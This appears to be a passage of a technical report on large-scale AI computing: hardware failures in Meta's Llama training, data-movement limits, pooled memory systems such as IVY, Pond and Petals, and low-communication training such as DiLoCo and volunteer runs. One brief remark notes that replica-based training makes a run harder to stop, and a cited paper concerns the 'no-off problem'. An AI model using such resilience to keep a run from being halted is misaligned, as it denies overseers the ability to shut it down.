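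Using 16-bit numbers would halve the traffic again, but rounding errors can make training unstable, and Meta kept 32 bits for merging gradients. Each message also adds a fixed delay, however little data it carries. Engineers training Apertus, a Swiss language model, found that these delays added up even when the links had spare bandwidth. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how they reduced the delays by packing many small gradient exchanges into fewer large ones. Developers can also let the copies train separately for many steps between exchanges, which matters most when the copies are in different cities.

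### Failures and recovery

Because the GPUs in such a run work in lockstep, the failure of one can stop all of them. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of these, for things like software updates. The other 419 were unexpected, with about one every three hours.

The hardware was not especially unreliable. The GPU time in those 54 days equals about 2,400 years on one GPU, so there was one failure for every 5.8 years of GPU time. At that rate, someone with a single GPU might replace it before a failure interrupted a job. Google's clusters of cheap PCs broke down more often, but MapReduce only had to repeat the failed machine's tasks, whereas one failure in lockstep training makes every GPU lose its work since the last save.

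Salpekar and colleagues published a similar record for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU processor | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices attached through the server's expansion slots | Not listed separately | 122 (18%) |
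| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), including other numerical errors |
| All causes | 419 | 678 |

The Llama paper prints 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35%.

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. It causes few interruptions but is hard to trace. The 37 numerical failures in the later job came from seven machines, and some took Meta's engineers several days to explain. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters in a two-trillion-parameter model suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Google has estimated that such corruption occurs in its Gemini training runs every week or two, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

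The usual protection against failures is checkpointing, in which the GPUs periodically save the state of the model and the training process to storage. After a failure, the operator replaces the broken machine with a spare and restarts the whole job from the last checkpoint. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems in almost every week of training K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 60 servers with eight GPUs each, with four more servers in reserve.

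Frequent checkpoints delay the GPUs and strain the storage system, but infrequent ones leave more work to repeat after a failure. A job that fails every three hours and saves every half hour, for example, loses an average of 15 minutes of work per failure, or about 8% of its time. Meta's storage could take in two terabytes per second, so a checkpoint would have taken little more than half a minute even if all 16,384 GPUs had each saved four gigabytes, the most any of them needed to. With fast saves and automatic restarts, Llama's training made useful progress for over 90% of the elapsed time, and engineers had to make major interventions only three times in the 54 days.

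A GPU that is slow but has not failed can also slow down thousands of others, and the network may appear to be at fault. Meta found that its job ran 1 to 2% slower at midday because warmer weather heated the chips. When all the GPUs paused or resumed together, the data centre's power draw could change by tens of megawatts, which strained the electricity grid.

Restarting everything after each failure works less well as pools grow. Salpekar and colleagues report 95 to 97% useful time on 32,000 GPUs, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 97% for ByteDance over three months on 9,600. But for 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes and a restart time of ten minutes, which would leave 44% of the time for training. Reconnecting the GPUs alone took about 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds with 16,000.

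Their solution was to divide the pool into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a full copy of the model, and to restart only the replica that fails. The others continue with slightly smaller batches. Suppose the failed replica is ready to return while the rest are on step 100. It copies the model's state as of the end of step 99 from a healthy replica, then contributes zeros to the all-reduce at the end of step 100. It receives the same merged gradient as the others, makes the same adjustment and joins in fully at step 101. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay per failure from ten minutes to three, which would raise useful training time to 80%.

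The size of this gain depends heavily on the failure rate. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, as Llama's did, the same rate on 100,000 GPUs would mean a failure about every 50 minutes, and the old method would already achieve 80%. Meta could run only one test at full size, and it checked the effect on model quality with just 256 GPUs.

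The replicas also make a run harder to stop. In ordinary lockstep training, unplugging a single server halts training until the operator restarts the job, but with replicas the rest of the pool keeps training.

### How much of the growth came from larger pools

The computation that goes into leading AI models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Epoch AI divided this growth into three parts.

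| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

So larger pools were the biggest single source of growth, but accounted for less than half of it. Their share was 48% when Epoch AI counted only the five largest models at any time. The three rates multiply to about 3.6 rather than 4.2 because the data on many models are incomplete. In *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Rahman reports that the trend ran from 800 GPUs for a Google model in 2016 to 16,384 for Llama in 2024.

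Pools may have to supply more of the growth because training runs can't keep getting longer. A model that takes too long to train is out of date when it is released. Epoch AI estimates that the longest run worth doing is about nine months and expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, they could sustain the growth by building clusters faster or by spreading training across several clusters.

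These figures measure what goes into a model, not directly what it can do. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also claims that more computing power, electricity and data have consistently led to better performance. Meta's work on Llama offers some support. Its researchers trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP each and used them, along with the older Llama 2 models, to work out how scores on a test of school science questions rose with computation. They then predicted the score of the 405-billion-parameter model, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The prediction was only slightly too low, which is impressive for such a large extrapolation, but it covered only one test.

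The prediction also depended on total FLOP, not the number of chips, so half as many GPUs running for twice as long could have produced much the same Llama. The larger pool let Meta finish the model in months, whereas one GPU running at the same speed would have needed about 3,000 years.

### The data-movement limit

Even if nothing broke, a pool could become too large for its job. When more GPUs share a matrix multiplication, each gets a smaller piece, and small pieces are inefficient. Multiplying two matrices with d rows and d columns takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers in and out of memory. If d halves, the arithmetic falls to an eighth but the data falls only to a quarter. Past some point, the GPUs spend most of their time waiting for data.

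In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that, with the hardware and methods of the time, the efficiency of a three-month run would start falling at about 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred times the largest run to date. They thought developers would reach that size in about three years. Specialised networks already on sale could raise the threshold to about 10³⁰, but at about 10³¹ they expected latency to make a larger run impossible at any price. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plainer account of the same work, puts the start of the fall in efficiency at 2 × 10²⁸ and the latency limit at 2 × 10³¹.

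Latency limits the size of a training run even if more GPUs are added, because the training steps have to happen one after another. If a model has 120 layers with two matrix multiplications each, and the GPUs have to exchange results after each multiplication, both on the way forward through the layers and on the way back, each step requires 480 exchanges. If each exchange takes at least nine microseconds, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so a three-month run can include at most about 1.8 billion steps. At four million tokens per step, the model can train on about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By a common rule of thumb, a model should train on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model that can be trained in that time has nearly 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

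Larger batches would help because the same amount of text would need fewer steps. But beyond a certain size, extra text in a batch improves each adjustment less and less, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how quickly that size grows with the model. Epoch AI calculated that efficiency would start to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, rather than 2 × 10²⁸, under one newly published estimate that was more optimistic than its own assumption. The limit is only a rough guide to when growth will slow, because changing one assumption can move it a hundredfold.

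Two years later, the forecast remains largely untested. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still presents the same two limits as projections. The two largest sites in November 2026 averaged about a million H100-equivalents. At the per-chip speed Meta achieved with Llama, a site of that size would complete about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, less than a third of the amount at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected trouble to begin. Epoch AI had set hardware failures aside as an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit, but they were the first problem Meta had to solve at 100,000 GPUs.

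## Pooling memory to run what no single machine can hold

A single GPU could not have trained Llama 3.1 405B, even with unlimited time. The model takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the GPUs Meta used had 80 gigabytes of memory each. A slow processor only delays a result, but a program that runs out of memory either stops with an error or keeps part of its data in slower storage, usually on a disk.

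Operating systems do the latter automatically, using a technique called virtual memory. They divide a program's data into blocks of a few kilobytes, called pages, and keep some in memory and the rest on disk. When the program needs a page that is not in memory (a page fault), the system pauses the program and fetches the page, often moving another page out to make room. This is harmless if faults are rare. But on the workstations used in *Implementing Global Memory Management in a Workstation Cluster* (Feeley, Morgan and colleagues, 1995), reading from memory was over a thousand times faster than reading from disk. A program that faulted constantly therefore ran at the speed of the disk, however fast its processor was.

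### One memory across several machines

A machine can use other machines' memory in place of its disk. Li and Hudak, in *Memory Coherence in Shared Virtual Memory Systems* (1989), went further and gave programs on separate machines a single set of memory addresses. A program could read or write any address, and the system fetched the relevant page from whichever machine had it, so programmers no longer had to write code to send data between machines. Engineers now call this distributed shared memory.

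The difficulty is keeping copies consistent. Suppose machines A and B each have a copy of a page that contains a bank balance of $100, and a program on A adds $50. If only A's copy changes, a program on B may refuse a payment because of an out-of-date number. Li and Hudak call a memory coherent if every read returns the value most recently written to that address. Their system, IVY, let many machines hold read-only copies of a page, but only one machine at a time could hold a copy that programs could change:

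1. Both copies start as read-only, so the attempt to write on A causes a page fault.
2. A obtains write access from the page's current owner, and B discards its copy.
3. A becomes the owner, and the program changes the balance to $150.
4. When a program on B next reads the balance, B has no copy, so another fault occurs. A's copy becomes read-only again, and A sends B a new copy showing $150.

B never reads the old balance, but every exchange takes time on the network. If programs on A and B keep writing to the same page, even to different numbers on it, the page travels back and forth and both programs spend most of their time waiting. Smaller pages make these conflicts rarer. But on the networks of the time, a message of a thousand bytes took little longer to send than one of ten, so Li and Hudak favoured pages of about a kilobyte.

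A central directory of page owners could have become a bottleneck. In the version that worked best, each machine kept only a guess at each page's owner and forwarded requests there. With N machines, a request needed at most N − 1 messages to reach the true owner, and in tests the guess was usually right.

Li and Hudak ran IVY on up to eight workstations. One physics program sped up by more than the number of machines. Its data did not fit in one machine's memory, so a single workstation spent much of its time moving pages to and from disk, whereas several machines together could hold all the data. N machines can be at most N times as fast as one only if the one has enough memory. With a smaller problem that fitted on one machine, the speedup no longer exceeded the number of machines.

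IVY did badly on a program that multiplied two long lists of numbers pair by pair and added up the results. When both lists started on one machine, extra machines gave no speedup, because moving the numbers took too long compared with the little arithmetic done on them.

### Borrowing idle memory

The Berkeley researchers who wanted to replace supercomputers with office workstations also proposed network RAM, in which a workstation that ran short of memory would send pages to an idle machine's memory instead of to its own disk. Anderson and colleagues estimated that fetching eight kilobytes over a fast switched network would take 1.45 milliseconds from another machine's memory and 16.25 milliseconds from that machine's disk. In their simulations, programs using network RAM ran 10 to 30% slower than with enough memory of their own, and 5 to 10 times faster than when paging to disk.

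The gains were smaller in a working system. Feeley and colleagues added memory sharing to the operating system of a cluster of up to 20 workstations, and memory-intensive programs ran 1.5 to 3.5 times faster. That was close to the best possible on their equipment, where reading from another machine's memory was only two to ten times faster than reading from disk.

The system tried to discard whichever page had gone unused the longest anywhere in the cluster. Every 5 to 10 seconds, one machine collected a summary of page ages from the others and worked out where the oldest pages were. The machine with the most idle pages then coordinated the next round.

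Anderson and colleagues had thought ordinary Ethernet too slow for borrowing memory. Markatos and Dramitinos, in *Implementation of a Reliable Remote Memory Pager* (1996), found that it was still faster than a local disk, though they took their measurements when the network was almost idle. They were more concerned about crashes, because if a machine that lends memory fails, programs on the borrowing machines, including the system programs those machines need to keep running, lose some of their data and fail too.

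Feeley and colleagues had guarded against crashes by keeping a copy of every lent page on disk. To avoid using the disk, Markatos and Dramitinos kept redundant data in memory. The simplest way to do this is to store every page on two machines, but that takes twice as much memory. Their alternative was to group pages held on different machines and store one extra page per group, calculated so that any one lost page could be reconstructed from the others, much as a missing number in a column can be worked out from the total. With ten lending machines, this means sending one extra page for every ten, but it protects against only one crash at a time.

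### Memory pools in today's data centres

Software caused much of the delay in these early systems. Copying data and preparing messages took 0.65 of the 1.45 milliseconds in the Berkeley estimate. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) avoids most of that work by letting a network card read or write another machine's memory with little involvement from the processors.

*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan et al., 2026) describes how remote direct memory access (RDMA) works between GPUs. Data leaves one GPU's memory through the server's internal links, a network card sends it across the data centre, and the card at the other end writes it directly into the receiving GPU's memory. RDMA needs a network that loses almost no data, so it rarely works over the open internet. Internet traffic also needs encryption,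 which normally runs on the processors that RDMA bypasses.

Inside some racks, a GPU can read and write the memory of other GPUs by address, much as it does its own. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, announced in 2024, connects 72 GPUs with 192 gigabytes each, or about 13.8 terabytes in total. Each GPU can read its own memory at about eight terabytes per second, but its links to the rest of the rack carry only about 0.9 terabytes per second in each direction. Those links are still 18 times as fast as the ones between Meta's servers in the Llama run.

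Cloud providers have a different reason to pool memory, which can account for half the cost of a server but often goes unused. They rent out shares of their servers as virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A server often runs out of processor cores to rent while some of its memory is still free, and that memory is then stranded. In *Pond*, Li, Berger and colleagues (2022) studied 100 clusters in Microsoft's Azure cloud over 75 days. When customers had rented about 85% of the cores, over 10% of the memory was stranded on average, and up to 25% in the worst cases. About half of all virtual machines never used more than half of their rented memory.

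Pond, a proposed system for pooling memory, uses Compute Express Link (CXL), a standard that lets a processor read memory outside its server with the same instructions it uses for local memory, without page faults. Eight to 16 processors share a pool, and a controller assigns each one-gigabyte slice to at most one server at a time. Unlike IVY, Pond doesn't let servers share data, so it doesn't need to keep copies consistent between them.

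Li and colleagues expected such a pool to add 70 to 90 nanoseconds to each read. A read from a server's own memory took 78 nanoseconds on their Intel machines, so a read from the pool would take about twice as long. They tested 158 programs running entirely on slower memory.

| Extra delay per read | Programs slowed by less than 5% | Programs slowed by more than 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 64 nanoseconds | 43% | 21% |
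| 140 nanoseconds | 37% | More than 37% |

Pond therefore predicts how much memory each customer will leave untouched and supplies that part from the pool. It also uses the pool for programs that the delay is unlikely to slow. If the prediction is wrong, Pond moves the virtual machine to local memory. Li and colleagues calculated that Azure would need 7% less memory, with performance within 1 to 5% of normal, and estimated that this would save a large provider hundreds of millions of dollars. They had no CXL pool to test, so they imitated the delay by making programs use memory attached to a second processor. They calculated the savings by replaying records of past rentals.

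Companies that run language models also pool the models' caches. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the GPUs cache intermediate results for the earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. For a model the size of OPT-175B (175 billion parameters), this cache takes up 9.6 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens, according to *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023).

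If a thousand users ask about the same long document, the cached results for it are the same, so one server can compute them and the others can fetch them. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi chatbot, pools the ordinary memory and disks of its GPU servers for this purpose. The Berkeley group simulated the same idea for files in 1994 and found that sharing the file caches of 42 workstations halved disk reads. Fetching is only worthwhile if it is faster than recomputing the results. A link of 50 gigabytes per second delivers 9.6 gigabytes in a fifth of a second, but a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes almost 13 minutes.

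### A model with 671 billion parameters

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. The GPUs Meta used for Llama hold 80 gigabytes each, so the model needs at least nine of them. A standard server has eight, which hold 640 gigabytes in total, 31 too few. At two bytes per parameter, the model would need 17 GPUs.

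Nine GPUs leave only 49 gigabytes for everything else. If the model's cache were as large as OPT-175B's, that would be enough to hold the cache for five texts of 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek designed its model to need a much smaller cache, but a service with thousands of simultaneous users still needs many more than nine GPUs.

The arithmetic is much less demanding, because DeepSeek-V3 consists largely of "experts" and uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. The next token may use different experts, though, so the whole model has to be available. A pool with modest processing speed can therefore hold a very large model, which is a reason to consider memory as well as speed when setting reporting thresholds.

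Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because the GPUs also have to store gradients and other data for adjusting the parameters. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) puts the memory needed to retrain all of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, at almost three terabytes. Running BLOOM takes 352 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At the same memory per parameter as retraining BLOOM, training a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 11 terabytes, most of the memory in an NVL72 rack.

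### Running a model on volunteers' machines

Very few individuals own nine data-centre GPUs, but many own one gaming GPU. Petals, which its developers released in 2022 and demonstrated with BLOOM, lets owners of gaming GPUs jointly hold a large model and run it over the internet. A gaming GPU such as Nvidia's RTX 3070 can do BLOOM's arithmetic for one token in less than a second, but has only eight gigabytes of memory. Holding the model takes 44 of them at two bytes per parameter, or 22 at one byte. The lower precision hardly affected BLOOM's scores on standard tests. A model with 671 billion parameters would need 84 at one byte per parameter.

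Petals uses pipeline parallelism, with each volunteer's machine, or server, holding several of the model's layers. The user's computer converts the text into lists of numbers, sends them to the first server, and uses the last server's output to work out the next token. This process repeats for each new token.

Servers choose their own layers, without central assignment, and list them in a directory that the participants store jointly. A new server looks up which layers are slowest and takes those, and existing servers switch layers if a departure leaves a gap. The user's computer measures its delay to nearby servers and picks the fastest chain of them that covers the whole model.

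Borzunov and colleagues compared several ways of running BLOOM for a single user.

| Set-up | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| One data-centre server with eight A100 GPUs | 3.95 |
| Petals, 12 simulated servers, 1 billion bits per second, round trip under 5 milliseconds | 1.24 |
| The same, with a tenth of the bandwidth | 1.24 |
| The same, with a tenth of the bandwidth and a 100-millisecond round trip | 0.57 |
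| Petals, 14 real servers in Europe and North America | 0.83 |
| One A100 GPU fetching the parameters from ordinary memory, theoretical maximum | 0.18 |

At 0.83 tokens per second, a 100-word answer takes at least two minutes. This is slow for a conversation, but over four times as fast as the best one expensive GPU could do by reading the parameters from ordinary memory. The single GPU has to load 176 gigabytes for every token, which takes 5.5 seconds even over a very fast internal link. In Petals, the parameters stay where they are and only the intermediate results travel. For a model the size of OPT-175B, these come to about 24 kilobytes per token at each hop, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can send in two milliseconds. Cutting bandwidth tenfold therefore made no difference in the test, but a longer delay at each hop more than halved the speed.

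The advantage shrinks when the model processes many texts at once. When Borzunov and colleagues ran 64 texts together, the 14 volunteers' machines processed 179 tokens per second. The single A100 could in theory process 170, because it could use each parameter for all 64 texts before fetching the next. Three A100s doing the same could reach 325.

Smaller models run faster. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) credits Petals with up to six tokens per second on a model with 70 billion parameters. *Parallax* (2025) criticises Petals for lacking overall scheduling of requests and describes a system, also called Parallax, that adds it. According to *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026), Parallax cut the 99th-percentile request delay by a factor of up to 2.6 compared with other decentralised systems.

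Chen and colleagues split a model with about 30 billion parameters across three gaming GPUs and used Petals to run 32 requests at a time, first in a data centre and then with the machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Communication took up 17.8% of the running time in the data centre and 56.6% across the three states. Bandwidth mattered here because the 32 requests produced 416 kilobytes of intermediate results per hop, and the slowest link carried only 76.5 million bits per second.

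The lack of RDMA made little difference because moving data between the GPUs, processors and network cards took about three milliseconds, compared with 58 for sending it over the internet. Chen and colleagues' system, BloomBee, therefore concentrates on sending less. It compresses the results, fits more layers on each machine to reduce the number of hops, and leaves out machines whose connections are too slow. This let it process up to 1.76 times as much text per second as earlier systems.

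### Failures, privacy and cheating

A pool that splits one program across many memories can fail whenever any of them fails. If each volunteer has a 1% chance of leaving during a conversation, a chain of 22 will lose at least one about 20% of the time, and a chain of 44 about 36% of the time. When a server leaves, its part of the cache is lost. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a record of everything it has sent to each stage. A replacement server receives this record and rebuilds the missing part of the cache, while the other servers keep theirs.

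In Pond, one broken controller can disrupt virtual machines on several servers at once. Li and colleagues chose not to spread each server's pooled data over several controllers, because all of that data would then depend on every one of them. As a result, a failure affects only virtual machines with memory on the broken controller. If the software that assigns slices of pooled memory fails, programs can keep using the memory they already have, but the system cannot reassign it until the software recovers.

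Pooling also puts one person's data on another person's machine. Like the Berkeley group, Feeley and colleagues assumed the machines could trust one another. Cloud customers are strangers to one another, so Pond's controller checks every read and write and blocks any server that tries to use another's slice of memory. Petals has no equivalent protection, and whoever runs the model's first layers can reconstruct the user's text from the numbers they receive. Borzunov and colleagues advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or set up a private pool.

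Volunteers can also return false results, either to influence someone's output or, if the network pays them, to collect the reward without doing the work. Borzunov and colleagues suggested that servers put down a deposit and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each input and output. Anyone with the same input could then repeat the calculation and claim the deposit if the answer was wrong. They acknowledged that some wrong answers would still get through, and that a trusted third party would have to confirm each mismatch, which would give the network a central authority it otherwise avoids.

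## Training AI models across distant sites and on contributed machines

Petals lets volunteers run a trained model over the internet. Training a model that way is harder because the machines must also repeatedly combine their updates, and for a large model this means transferring hundreds of gigabytes each time.

Large AI companies and small start-ups both want to train models on scattered machines, but for different reasons. The large companies can afford the chips but have trouble finding enough electricity for them in one place. Mark Zuckerberg, quoted in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Training across several sites would let these companies put smaller data centres wherever the grid has spare power and use them all for one training run. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect, Pluralis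 and Covenant AI have no giant data centres, so they hope to train large models on machines that other people contribute.

Epoch AI uses the term "decentralized training" both for training across one company's distant sites and for training on contributed machines, but the engineering is very different. A company can lay its own fibre between its sites, while contributors have to use their existing internet connections. The company also controls the whole run, whereas some of the start-ups hope to do without a central controller.

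### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

If current trends continue, the largest training clusters will need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, about ten times what Amazon's New Carlisle site has now. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said some locations could readily supply one gigawatt, but even five would "take some work". Utilities worry about building power lines for a customer that might go bankrupt. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over four and a half years to process.

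Smaller amounts of power are easier to find, because many power stations run only when demand peaks. The Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland, for example, produces about 2% of what it could over a year. Epoch AI picked 23 such plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data centre near each one, with 4,800 kilometres of fibre connecting them.

Together these sites would have about 3.7 million GPUs. In 100 days they could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as xAI used for Grok 4, the largest training run at the time. The sites would use data parallelism, each with a full copy of the model, and merge their gradients with an all-reduce. Epoch AI worked out whether they could do this quickly enough:

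1. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the largest size Epoch AI thought useful, that takes about 1.8 million steps.
2. To fit 1.8 million steps into 100 days, each has to take about 4.8 seconds. If merging is to lengthen the run by no more than about 5%, it has to take less than 250 milliseconds per step.
3. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The switches at 23 sites add less than one millisecond.
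4. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. A link of six petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second sends this in about 190 milliseconds, which brings the total to roughly 220.

A six-petabit link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimated that the whole network would cost only $410 million, including $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 0.5% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the racks of GPUs would cost another $150 billion.

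The batch size is the least certain number in this calculation. Epoch AI extrapolated it from much smaller runs, and DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was only 63 million tokens. If the largest useful batch were a quarter of Epoch AI's figure, each step would have to take 1.2 seconds, and merging would lengthen the run by 18%. Quadrupling the bandwidth would cut that to about 6%. Most of the cost of fibre comes from burying it, so at Epoch AI's prices the higher-bandwidth network would still cost just under 1% of construction.

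Money is therefore a minor obstacle, but the company would need permits and skilled workers in many states, and each long link would be one more thing that could break. The company would also be betting that future training methods won't need much more communication than today's. Epoch AI expects companies to build single campuses for as long as they can get the power, and to spread a training run over many sites mainly at scales above 10 gigawatts.

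Some companies have already taken steps towards training models across distant sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between several neighbouring data-centre buildings. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft is building a network of large data centres, including its Wisconsin site, to train models across several regions. Nvidia's test is the best evidence that distance alone does not prevent such training, but it involved two sites rather than 23.

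### Local SGD and DiLoCo

Merging gradients at every step is too slow to be practical over an ordinary internet connection. Each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model has to send 560 gigabytes per merge, which would take about 12 hours at 100 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculated that training DeepSeek-V3 this way, over home connections with 60-megabit-per-second uploads, would take 5,000 years.

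Local SGD (short for stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary way of training) reduces communication by having each copy of the model take many steps on its own before the copies average their parameters. If they do this every 500 steps, the 12 hours of communication add about 90 seconds per step.

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), from 2023, is a refinement of local SGD that gives better models than plain averaging. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe how it works:

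1. Every site starts a round with the same parameters and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, H.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result shows how far, and in which direction, H steps of training have moved each parameter.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. They treat the average as if it were a single large gradient and use it to update the shared parameters. This update has momentum, which means that it also continues part of the way in the direction of earlier rounds.
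6. All sites copy the updated parameters and start the next round.

With M sites, the average in step 4 is

outer gradient = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (starting parameters − new parameters)

Suppose there are two sites and one parameter starts the round at 2.00. After 500 steps it is 1.90 at the first site and 1.80 at the second. The decreases of 0.10 and 0.20 average 0.15, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 1.85. If earlier rounds had also lowered it, DiLoCo would set it somewhat below 1.85.

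The original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between mergers with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI. But 90 seconds of communication per step is still too slow. In a 2026 run with a 72-billion-parameter model, each step took the participants' machines about 40 seconds, so adding 90 seconds would have left them idle more than two-thirds of the time.

Developers therefore shrink the messages as well. They can round each number from 32 bits to four, which cuts the 90 seconds to about 11. They can also send only the largest changes. To avoid losing the rest for good, each copy keeps a running total of what it has left out and adds it to the next message.

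### Training without waiting for the slowest site

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent but still sends it all at once, so a link is idle for hundreds of steps and then overloaded. Streaming DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the model into fragments and merges them at different times. If there are 24 fragments and each is merged every 24 steps, the sites exchange one fragment per step. They also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the merged version a step or two later. Epoch AI estimates that DiLoCo, streaming and four-bit numbers together cut the bandwidth needed 100-fold.

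In both methods, all the sites have to keep pace with one another, so a breakdown at one can hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, removes this dependence. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model and never waits for the others. A separate program called the syncer holds the shared parameters. When a fragment is due for merging, the syncer does the following:

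1. It waits until a minimum number of learners have reported their progress. In most of Google's tests the minimum was one.
2. If there is time to spare before the learners need the result, it waits a little longer for others to report.
3. It collects the fragment from the learners that have reported and averages their changes. Learners that have processed more text count for more.
4. It updates the shared copy, with momentum as before, and sends the new fragment to the learners, which overwrite their own versions.

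A learner that fails misses some of these rounds and catches up when it returns. The replicas that Meta tested on 98,000 GPUs also confine a failure to one part of the pool, but they merge gradients at every step, so they need much faster links.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested the method with simulated failures. They assumed 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, which means one failure every 26 seconds. With eight learners, 88% of the computing time went on useful training, compared with 58% for conventional training that can drop broken chips and carry on, and 27% for conventional training that can't. A model with five billion parameters scored about the same on standard tests whichever way they trained it, and they found no clear loss of quality in models of up to nine billion parameters. However, they had only thousands of real chips, and leading models are far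 larger than nine billion parameters.

The short extra wait in step 2 improved the results. In a test that mixed two generations of Google's chips, a small model averaged 51.4 on language tests when the syncer waited for only one learner, and 55.3 when it waited a little longer. Waiting for all eight learners gave 54.4 and left chips idle 16% of the time.

Google has also used the method between real sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of two to five billion bits per second, which existing connections between data centres can supply. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation over the same distances. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 billion bits per second, compared with 198 billion for conventional training.

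Google is interested in training across distant sites both because power is scarce and because it wants to use idle chips. In one experiment, Douillard, Rush and colleagues quadrupled the number of learners for part of a run to simulate borrowing machines overnight. This shortened the run by 38%. Conventional training, which lost time whenever machines joined, was shortened by 20% with the same borrowed chips.

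"Decoupled" refers to the timing, not to who is in control. Google owned all the chips in these tests, and every learner received its updates from the syncer.

### Runs on contributed machines

Volunteers were training small models together before DiLoCo existed. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 run in which a community using consumer hardware finished a job in 22 days that would have taken a standard eight-GPU server more than three months.

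INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect completed in 2024, was much larger, with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Prime Intellect decided who could take part, and up to 14 participants each supplied a server with eight H100 GPUs. Each server trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps at a time, which took 38 minutes. The servers then spent about eight minutes merging the copies with DiLoCo, using 8-bit numbers, so the GPUs were computing for about 82% of the time.

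Covenant AI removed that restriction for Covenant-72B, which it announced in March 2026. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs could join without permission and earn rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 70 participants over the run. An average of 17 contributed to each round, so only about 135 GPUs were contributing to the model at any time.

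Because strangers could join the run, a program called a validator checked their work. After each round of 30 steps, participants uploaded their updates to cloud storage. To score an update, the validator applied it to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved. Scoring every update in full would have been too slow, so the validator tested a sample each round and kept a running ranking. Each participant was assigned its own portion of the training data, so an update that helped more on other data than on the assigned portion suggested that the participant had copied someone else's work. The validator selected up to 20 of the best updates, which every participant downloaded and merged.

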